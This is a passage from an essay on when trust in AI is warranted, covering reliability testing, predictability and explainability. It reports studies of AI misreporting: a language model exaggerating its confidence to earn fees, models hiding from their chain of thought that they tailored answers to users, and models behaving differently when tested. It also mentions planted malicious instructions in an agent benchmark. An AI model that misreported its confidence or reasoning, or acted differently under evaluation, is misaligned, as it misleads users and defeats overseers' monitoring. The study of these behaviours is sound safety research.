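Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives calls alleging child maltreatment a score of up to 20. An investigation is mandatory above a threshold, and below it a human screener decides. Dorsch and Deroy propose that the tool should also report how reliable the process behind each score is, since a score of 18 means something different at 80% confidence than at 20%. They cite experiments by Zhang and co-authors in which such information helped people judge when to rely on an AI system's advice. But one measure they mention, the F1 score, doesn't show which individual scores to doubt, because it describes performance on a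 whole set of cases. It combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.

Reported confidence also helps only if the report is honest. Arghal and colleagues study an agent that earns its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that any exaggeration would come from the incentives rather than from misjudging its own ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate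 that such reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation, and that even a user who fully understood the agent's strategy could recover less than a third of that loss. A system can therefore detect when it should not answer and still fail to abstain.

### The case for settling for reliability

Dorsch and Deroy also argue that AI does not need to be morally trustworthy, because reliability is enough. By moral trustworthiness they mean doing the right thing for the right reasons. They think current AI can't do this, since it neither understands moral norms as norms nor has emotions that would move it to follow them. Their more distinctive claim is that moral trustworthiness wouldn't help even if AI were capable of it.

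The families and the screener are vulnerable because the tool's score might be wrong, and the screener needs to be able to tell when it is. Replacing the tool with a morally perfect person would not provide this, because she could be good without knowing which facts predict maltreatment, and the screener could not judge from her character whether her score was accurate. An amoral agent that weighed the evidence correctly would be more useful.

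Dorsch and Deroy accept that moral trustworthiness matters when there is no track record. Someone might let a partner who has never cut hair give them a haircut, because the partner will at least be careful. They argue that machine learning systems trained on data with known correct answers need not lack such a record, because developers can measure their reliability. They also propose that scientific and policy writers speak of trustworthiness only when they mean something more than reliability.

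The argument is fairly convincing for the systems it covers, but it depends heavily on the restriction to tasks with known correct answers. A general-purpose agent often takes on tasks that nobody has tested it on, and its user is in much the same position as the person getting the haircut. Even for the screening tool, somebody had to decide what counted as a correct answer. The tool predicts whether child welfare services will become involved with a family in the long term, which is not the same as whether a child is being mistreated. It could predict involvement very reliably and still let down a family that cares about mistreatment. The fee-earning agent has the information that the screener would want, but reports it misleadingly.

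### How much testing buys

Someone who asks only that a system be reliable still has to find out how reliable it is. The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

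Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three for more than 30 trials, as a reminder to surgeons who report operations without complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that causes no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk of a serious reaction, about twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Lowering the bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

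The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials don't share causes of failure. Three hundred test questions written from one template may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent ones. It also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, so the result is weak evidence about inputs that an attacker chooses. Someone has to notice each failure, and the system has to behave in testing as it does in use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

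The bound is also not a best estimate, and Winkler and colleagues show that it can mislead people who treat it as one. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using 3/13,000 as the rate of false positives gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. An estimate that also drew on expert opinion about the test gives 5.3%. The bound seems cautious because it assumes more test errors, but here it made the disorder seem about a third as likely. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the trials with whatever else is known, although they show that the answer then depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

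Testing provides limited evidence when failures must be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no prior beliefs about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing can give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the record would apply only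 to that kind of environment and that version of the software, since a change to the software might introduce a new fault.

Other evidence provides only limited help. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at 11/12. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these sources supports somewhat stronger claims, but usually none close to one failure in a billion hours.

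Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also denied having set a single numerical limit for all systems, because what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence available.

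This limit is on the evidence, since an aircraft program might fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to know it. One solution is to require less of the software. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection.

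### A theorem about accuracy, trust and reasoning

A mathematical result from 2025 might seem to show that highly competent systems can never deserve trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
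- Some group of people trust it, meaning that they all assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that whenever a human can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. In its simplest version, a system A examines computer programs, outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know" for each, and always finishes. One can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A outputs "halts" and stops at once otherwise.

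If A outputs "halts", it is wrong, because G then runs forever. If it outputs "does not halt", it is also wrong, because G then halts. So if A is accurate, it has to output "don't know", and in that case G halts. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning to conclude that G halts, and so solve a problem that A can't.

Trust matters here because the human proof uses A's accuracy as a premise, so people who were unsure whether A was accurate would not have a proof. People also have an advantage unrelated to intelligence, since G responds to A's answer and not to theirs. Panigrahy and Sharan argue that the problem returns after every repair, because if developers build a new system that can handle G, someone can write a new program that runs that system. They say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

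Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, as long as the probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth and the system always finishes. For any such system, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it. Another version applies to problems with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, but an accurate, trusted system has to output "don't know" on it unless the system runs for nearly T steps.

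These definitions are much stricter than the everyday notions. Accuracy in the main theorem allows no false answers on any possible input, including inputs designed to defeat the system, whereas most contracts cover a limited range of cases and tolerate some errors. In the theorem, trust means taking the system's accuracy for granted, firmly enough to base a proof on it. People who trust a system in the ordinary sense are vulnerable because they accept that it might fail, and no number of error-free trials could show that it never will. A system could outperform every human on all practical tasks and still not meet the third definition because of G.

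The theorem therefore doesn't show that more capable systems deserve less trust in the ordinary sense, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem does mean that people who insist on a system that is never wrong will have to accept that it sometimes gives no answer, even to a question they could have answered themselves. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

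## Which behaviour must be predictable

Predictability was the hardest condition to place in the frameworks compared above, partly because people can predict several different things about a system. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for under $400. She might predict its next act, such as which airline's website it will open first. She might predict the outcome, that she will get a ticket for the right day. Or she might predict that the agent will keep within limits, such as not overspending or sending her passport number to a stranger. She could be nearly sure that it will keep within those limits without knowing which website it will open.

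### Relying on a stronger player

A well-known argument about predicting acts comes from chess. It is associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing about minds more intelligent than his own. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's memory of an editor's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

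Anyone who could predict the move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would make in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So anyone who played worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, couldn't predict all its moves. The programmers could still predict that it would play to win and that it would beat nearly everyone.

An observer can make the same predictions about how two systems will act but opposite predictions about the outcomes. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is identical for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found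 something she missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A doctor who gets a surprising recommendation from a diagnostic program has to decide whether the program has found something she missed or made a mistake, and she can't tell from the recommendation alone.

So relying on a system more able than oneself can't require predicting each of its acts. A chess club might play a match by post, under rules that allow computers, and make whatever move a strong program recommends. The members often can't guess the move and may not understand it afterwards, but they have excellent grounds for expecting to do better than they would alone. Predicting each act isn't necessary for relying on some simple systems either, and a password generator is only worth relying on if nobody can predict its next output.

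The argument does not apply to a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, where an adult can work out the best play, so no program can be a stronger player. It also rules out only the prediction of every move. A novice can often guess that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen.

### Where a forecast of the outcome comes from

Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would play to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, object that nobody is in this position with systems that learn their goals in training. They accept that safety doesn't require predicting every output. But they think it is a fallacy to say that knowing a system's goals makes prediction unnecessary, because finding out its goals already requires predicting what it will do. In their example, developers train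 a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth, and it becomes good at this. Once deployed with a supply of red paint, it paints the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red ground.

This objection works against anyone who assumes the goal and deduces the outcome, but less well against someone who forecasts the outcome from a record. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that people bet on chess experts because of their past results, without being able to follow how the experts think. A record of wins is equally good evidence about a chess program whose goals nobody has identified. This method stops working in conditions the record doesn't cover, as with the robot, whose record covered only labyrinths without paint.

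Some contracts don't require the user to predict the outcome. A mathematician may have no idea whether a system will solve an open problem, but she can sensibly rely on it if it will return either a proof that a checking program accepts or a report that it found none.

### Predicting that limits will hold

The mathematician predicts a limit, that no faulty proof will reach her. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives another example. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

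The novice can be so confident without knowing anything about the program's aims mainly because the program has no arms. An agent with access to a user's email and bank account has the equivalent of arms. To predict what it won't do, the user needs either restrictions on that access or evidence about how the agent behaves with it.

For such agents, outcomes and limits need separate measurements, because an agent can finish a job by breaking a rule or keep every rule by doing nothing. ShellBench, a test from the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, gives agents tasks such as reconciling expenses and answering long email threads, sometimes with malicious instructions planted among the files. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of twelve models completed 62.5% of the tasks, and that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety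 check.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could predict the limits of a highly intelligent system. Their argument has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out what it will decide.
2. If a procedure could predict whether a system's behaviour would stay safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance.

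They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

A contract that tolerates one failure in 10,000 requires less than certainty, and people make confident forecasts of this kind about themselves. Before an operation, a surgeon can be almost sure that she won't decide halfway through to rob the patient, although she will deliberate about many other things. Some limits also don't depend on deliberation. If the traveller gives her agent a prepaid card with $400 on it, the agent can't spend more than that from the card.

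Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an earlier argument by Alfonseca and co-authors proves too little. The argument shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. But the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, and people still build dependable calculators.

### Whether predictability is a separate condition

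Warranted trust may require only that someone can predict the system will keep its contract, whatever mixture of acts, outcomes and limits the contract covers. The chess argument does not refute this weaker claim.

In the constitutive sense, this is false. A system can keep its contract even if nobody is able to foresee that it will, so a forecast isn't part of what makes it trustworthy. In the evidential sense, the claim is true but says almost nothing new. If trust in AI is trust in a contract, as Jacovi and colleagues hold, then predicting that the contract will hold is simply what trusting the system consists of. Shen's formal version makes this explicit. He scores a system's trustworthiness as

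P(the system succeeds on the contract | evidence about its behaviour).

Evidence of competence or of alignment can raise this probability. Adding predictability as a further condition would be redundant, just as it would be redundant to require a train to arrive on time after requiring it to leave on time and meet no delays.

Still, some lists include predictability as a separate entry, in a narrower sense. ABI+, for example, adds it to Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity. Shen keeps only ability and predictability for AI, arguing that a tool can't be benevolent or have principles, and takes predictability to mean consistent behaviour. Consistency seems a more promising candidate for a separate condition, because an absent-minded friend may be able to water the plants and mean well, but still forget every third time.

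Whether the friend lacks a third quality depends on how strictly we define competence. If competence means being able to water plants, he has it, and his fault is inconsistency. If it means being able to do what the contract requires as often as it requires, he isn't competent to look after plants that die when they miss a watering. The previous section's argument for competence depends on this stricter meaning, which makes a separate consistency condition redundant.

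### Working alongside a machine

People need to predict a system's acts when the contract requires this, usually because they have to act at the same time as the system. For example, a person clearing a table with a robot needs to know where its hand is going early enough to keep her own out of the way.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that can help someone watching a robot. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A path that improves one property can worsen the other.

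Suppose two bottles stand side by side and a robot is going to pick up the one on the right. Most people would expect it to reach straight for that bottle, but at the start of a straight reach they couldn't tell which bottle it was heading for. If the hand first swings out to the right, its goal is clear much sooner, but the path is less expected.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer with Bayes' rule, on which

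P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose, with invented figures, that she initially thinks the robot is equally likely to want either bottle. She gives a straight start a 50% chance if the robot wants the right-hand bottle and 40% if it wants the left. She gives a wide swing to the right a 10% chance if it wants the right-hand bottle and 1% if it wants the left. After a straight start, she should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, confident that the robot wants the right-hand bottle. After a swing, she should be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, confident. The swing is much better evidence of the goal, even though she considers it five times less likely than a straight start if the robot wants the right-hand bottle.

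Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two properties on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. Viewers tended to identify the goal correctly sooner when the reach was exaggerated, although the effect was small. They rated the direct reach as closer to what they had expected for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object. A movement can therefore be predictable to one person but not to another, even when both know the goal.

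Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who watched the most extreme path were less confident about the robot's goal than those who watched a moderately exaggerated one, and more likely to think it was heading for neither object.

Researchers who study planning, where a system chooses a sequence of actions, use an overlapping vocabulary. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define the terms as follows:

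- A plan is explicable to the extent that it is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal.
- It is predictable to the extent that it leaves the observer few possible continuations to choose between, given a known goal.
- It is legible to the extent that it leaves few possible goals.

"Explicable" here is close to what Dragan and colleagues call "predictable". It doesn't mean that someone can explain the system's reasoning. Behaviour can also have one of the first two properties on this list without the other. If several equally short routes lead to the goal, each is explicable, but an observer can't tell which one the robot will take. A robot with an arm that sticks out, on the other hand, might take a detour to avoid hitting a wall. Once it has set off, only one route may be left, so the observer can predict the rest of the journey even though it still looks strange to her.

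Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan can be explicable and predictable even if the observer is wrong about the goal, because the agent may produce the result she expects while doing something else. A planner can also use a model of the observer to hide its goal. Predictable behaviour is therefore fairly weak evidence of alignment, even if a system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

The robot at the table is therefore trustworthy only if people can predict its movements to some extent. If it did the same job in a locked cage, any path that got the bottles into the bin without breaking them would be acceptable.

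### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Google in November 2026, tests how consistently models answer easy questions. It has 544 questions that people can answer without expertise, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of sixteen correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

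The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Strict scores across all 18 models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

The leading models' errors are less erratic than the fall from about 97% to 86% may suggest. A model with a separate 97% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), well below 86%. The errors must therefore cluster, with the models right every time on most families and failing repeatedly on a few. Kelly and colleagues also found that mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers across the models, and that extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

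How a model's errors cluster affects how someone can sensibly rely on it. Two models might each be right 97% of the time, with one always failing on the same 3% of questions and the other failing at random. A user who learns which questions the first model gets wrong can avoid asking it those, much as the loan officer in Jacovi and colleagues' example can set aside scores for the group that the model handles badly. Asking the first model again doesn't help, because it fails on the same questions each time. With the second model, nobody can tell in advance which answers to doubt, but asking three times and taking the majority answer (on a yes-or-no question, for example) cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%.

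The same point applies to the warning in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks because its errors compound. A model with 97% accuracy per step would fail a 23-step task about half the time if its errors were independent and nobody corrected them. If the errors cluster in certain kinds of step, the failure rate depends on whether the task includes those kinds.

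Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions on which failure would look absurd. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes on the questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt.

Kelly and colleagues describe their results as a gap between a model's ceiling (what it can do at least once) and its floor (what it does every time). With four attempts allowed, the top five models scored 100%, so they were competent in the weak sense that they could do everything on the test. Whether they are competent in the stricter sense depends on the contract. A model that gets fifteen out of sixteen answers right may be good enough for someone who checks each answer, but unfit for an automated process that acts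 on all of them.

Near-perfect averages can also hide large differences. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, compares systems that succeed 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. Both could easily answer every question correctly on a 544-question test, but the first fails a hundred times as often.

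## Whether trust requires reasoning that can be explained

A chess club can do well by playing a strong program's moves without understanding any of them. In general, a system can fulfil its contract even if nobody understands how it does so. Explainable reasoning can therefore hardly be part of what makes every system trustworthy, although many writers on AI think that trust requires it. The exceptions are systems whose contracts include giving an explanation. For instance, US law, as Shen notes, requires lenders who refuse credit to identify the main factors behind the applicant's score, and this can help the applicant contest the decision.

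A more plausible claim is that nobody could have good enough grounds for trusting a system whose reasoning nobody can explain. NIST seems to have taken this position before its 2023 framework. According to Shen, it held that explainability is necessary to determine that a system is trustworthy.

### The case for requiring an explanation

Winikoff's case for requiring explanation relied partly on physicians' stated preferences. Another argument does not depend on what anyone prefers:

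1. Trust in a system is warranted only if there is good reason to believe that it is competent and that it will serve the interests of the person relying on it.
2. Whether it serves those interests depends partly on how and why it reaches its decisions.
3. Nobody can have good reason to believe anything about how and why a system reaches its decisions unless somebody can explain them.
4. Therefore trust in a system is warranted only if somebody can explain its decisions.

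Suppose a charity uses a program to choose which families receive emergency grants. The charity wants the money to go to families in need, regardless of their religion. If there are more needy families than grants, the program could pick a needy family every time and still favour churchgoers. Checking that every family that received a grant was in need would not reveal this bias.

Premise 3 is too strong, though. The charity could submit the same application twice, changing only the family's religion, and see whether the decision changed. This would show something about how the program decides, even if nobody looked inside it. But the charity can only run this test for factors it thinks of, and an explanation might reveal one that nobody suspected, such as the length of the application. The example therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that explanations can supply evidence that tests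 would miss.

### Relying on what nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London objected that medicine has never met such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium has long helped people with bipolar disorder, though researchers are still unsure why. Doctors had good grounds for using both drugs because they knew what happened to patients who took them.

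One such case is enough to refute the claim that warranted reliance always requires an explanation. But the analogy with AI has limits. Doctors can usually prescribe a drug for the same disease and at the same dose that researchers have studied, whereas people often ask a general-purpose model to do things that nobody has tried. Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

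Computational reliabilism, mentioned earlier, develops a similar idea. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán has since applied it to AI. Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence that can show an opaque system to be reliable:

- its technical performance, including how its developers collected the data and validated the results
- its basis in scientific practice, including the theories and published knowledge that it draws on
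- its acceptance by scientists and others after debate, replication and independent testing

They give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that suggested using baricitinib to treat the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system then became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. On this theory, such a debate makes relying on the system's output more justified, even though nobody has explained how the system works.

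Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that produces outputs of scientific value "more often than not". This is too weak a standard for many contracts, since a cancer program that was right 60% of the time would meet it. They worry that such a program could miss a patient's cancer and still count as reliable. Stating in the contract how many missed cancers are acceptable helps, because doctors can then check whether one more miss exceeds the limit. It is harder to remove their worry that evaluators, who rarely have all the relevant evidence about a system, may give too much weight to the few indicators they have.

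People often explain an opaque program with a second, simpler program that describes it, but then someone has to establish that the description is accurate. Explaining the second program with a third raises the same problem, which Durán and Pozzi call the transparency regress. One way to stop the regress is to test the explanation. Shen mentions an image classifier that, according to an analysis of its inner workings, identified chocolate sauce by detecting spoons. A researcher could edit out the spoons and see whether the classifier still identified the sauce. But if explanations need this kind of support, much of the justification for trust comes from testing, as computational reliabilism would predict.

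### Shen's argument for black-box testing

Shen goes further than London and Durán. He argues that being able to run a system at will is both necessary and sufficient for assessing whether to trust it, while being able to explain it is neither. He distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- At level 0, people don't know that the model exists, even if it makes decisions about them.
- At level 1, they know about it and may see examples of what it does, but they can run it only in limited ways.
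- At level 2, they can run it at will on any task and data, but they can't see inside it.
- At level 3, they can also see inside it and work out what it has learned and how it decides.

Shen's probability score for trustworthiness depends on evidence about the system's behaviour. He calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. A certificate can come from a test result, such as a low error rate on new data, or from an explanation. The discovery about the spoons, for example, predicts that the classifier will fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon. Explanations matter to trust only because they help predict behaviour.

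His argument is then short:

1. To assess a system's trustworthiness, it is sufficient to be able to collect evidence about how it behaves on arbitrary tasks and data.
2. Anyone with level 2 access can do this.
3. Therefore level 2 access is sufficient for assessing trustworthiness.
4. Therefore level 3 access, and with it explanation, is not necessary.

Shen adds that explanation alone is not sufficient. Programmers can trust a very simple program after reading its code, but they test complicated ones. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about some of his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

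"Sufficient" here could mean enough to produce some estimate of trustworthiness, or enough to justify a confident one. In the first, weaker sense, explanation would be sufficient too, and Shen accepts that people could in principle assess a system using only knowledge of its inner workings. He rejects explanation because it gives weak evidence about complex systems. That objection relies on the stronger sense, but in that sense black-box testing is not always sufficient either, because tests can also give weak evidence.

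The claim that testing is necessary needs a similar qualification. In the detailed argument, Shen claims only that testing is necessary for many real problems. A bank clerk who reads a three-line rule for overdraft fees can know what fees it will produce without running it.

Shen shows that explanation is unnecessary when tests can provide strong enough evidence. How often tests can provide it depends on whether they cover what the contract covers and whether the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

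### Whether tests can cover the contract

Shen distinguishes between estimating trustworthiness and inferring it. If evaluators have plenty of independent examples of the cases the contract covers, and a clear measure of success, they can estimate the success rate directly. Otherwise they have to test the system on something else and infer how it will do on those cases. Shen prefers estimation, partly because inference has often gone wrong. Some early medical models did well on patients from the hospital where the models were trained, and people wrongly concluded that they would do equally well at another hospital.

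For many important contracts, tests can't provide an estimate of how often an AI will fail. An agent that manages someone's affairs for a year will meet situations that nobody can sample in advance. Failures can also be too rare for any feasible number of tests to reveal, as with the aircraft software discussed earlier.

Some contracts are also too vague to test. Shen thinks people should state what they want in terms a computer can measure, even when they want ethical behaviour. That is good advice for a lender that can choose among definitions of fairness, but hard to follow for a request such as "look after my interests". Shen accepts that explanations are useful while a contract is vague. Someone who learns how a model makes its decisions may realise that it is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates.

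He also accepts that explanations can greatly reduce the data needed to judge a system, particularly when they reveal a weakness. Someone who knows that a classifier looks at the spoon can predict a whole class of errors without collecting any pictures. An explanation that makes the system look sound is less informative, because a classifier that looks at the sauce rather than the spoon could still misidentify the sauce. Explanations are therefore better at giving people reasons not to trust a system than at showing that they should.

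### Whether the system is a fixed tool

Shen treats an AI system as a deterministic tool that always produces the same output when given the same input, including any random numbers it uses. He points out that people are different because nobody can put a person in exactly the same situation twice.

This premise fits a diagnostic program that stays on one hospital's computer, but it fits many current products less well. A company can update a model that it runs on its own servers, so tests from March may not describe what customers use in June. An agent's input may also include old conversations, web pages and the user's email. One can still describe the agent as a fixed function of all this material, but the user controls very little of it. Shen acknowledges that a model becomes less deterministic from a person's point of view when its input is beyond their control.

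A more serious problem is that even a system that never changes can pass its tests and then fail in real use. For example, a deterministic program might follow its safety rules only when the file it receives has "test" in its name. It would pass every test that uses such files. Determinism guarantees only that the program will treat identical inputs identically, and a test is rarely identical to real use. Shen's argument therefore also needs the premise that the differences between the tests and real use don't affect how well the system keeps its contract.

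For a pacemaker or a skin-lesion classifier, that premise is often reasonable, and engineers can check the most likely exceptions. It is much less secure for a model that can recognise when it is being tested. Even impressive black-box results for such a model may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use, which is one reason researchers also look for evidence inside models.

Most people who use AI don't have level 2 access. Shen assigns level 1 to someone who uses a closed model through a web app with usage limits. Such users depend on developers or independent evaluators to run the tests, and they need good grounds for believing what those testers report.

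### When an explanation should increase trust

Even if explanation is not always necessary for trust, it may still help. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They hold that explanation supports trust in a system if and only if it helps to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor the system less. The condition isn't met when a doctor checks a program's diagnoses less often because she likes its coloured diagrams, since the diagrams give her no good reason to check less.

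Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can increase a user's warranted trust in a system. A doctor who studies the explanation of each diagnosis is monitoring the program, so on their definition she is not showing more trust in it. Explaining a finished program also doesn't make it more accurate. Developers might use explanations to find and fix faults, but Ferrario and Loi reply that the developers would then have to test the improved program, and that these tests, rather than the explanations, would justify the doctor's trust.

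Ferrario and Loi think explanation is more useful when the patient trusts the doctor and the program as a pair. Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The program is more accurate than she is on average, so she hesitates to overrule it. She then looks at a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the program and sees that they are far from the lesion, which gives her good reason to prefer her own judgement. If heat maps often help her in this way, the pair becomes more reliable, and patients have more reason to trust it. They conclude that the public can trust AI more if the people who use it do not trust it completely.

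Whether explanations make the pair more reliable is an empirical question. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program gets 100 out of 1,000 images wrong. Without heat maps, the dermatologist corrects 30 of these errors but overrules 20 correct diagnoses, so the pair makes 90 errors. If heat maps help her correct 60 errors and she still overrules 20 correct diagnoses, the pair makes 60 errors. But if they reassure her so much that she corrects only 10 errors and overrules 5 correct diagnoses, the pair makes 95 errors.

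Some evidence suggests that explanations can falsely reassure people. In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner report that transparency often failed to help people in an experiment recognise incorrect predictions. People made up to six times as many mistakes by following incorrect predictions as by ignoring correct ones. Shen cites another study in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when they could see how the model worked. Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients can treat explanation as a rough sign that a doctor and a program work well together, because there is seldom enough data to test each pair, but these two studies make it a fairly weak sign.

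### Whether stated reasoning is accurate

Reasoning models seem to offer explanations without extra work, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. A person or another model can read this text to look for mistakes or bad intentions. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and many co-authors described such monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The monitoring depends on the text recording what shaped the answer.

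To test whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate, researchers often ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and an accurate account should mention the hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Chen and co-authors used this method in a 2025 Anthropic study and found that reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

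A model's reasoning can also mention a hint without stating that the model is following it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore checked whether the reasoning explicitly stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue to the user's own views. The clue was either a plain summary of those views or raw material from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email.

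Among answers that matched the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. All the models were also less likely to record the decision when they had to work out the user's views.

Gema and colleagues calculate how often tailoring goes unrecorded as

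share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those that record the decision).

For example, if half of all answers follow the clue and 40% of those record the decision, 30% of all answers follow the clue without saying so. The models did worse on this measure too when the clues came from tools. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and user messages by at most seven percentage points.

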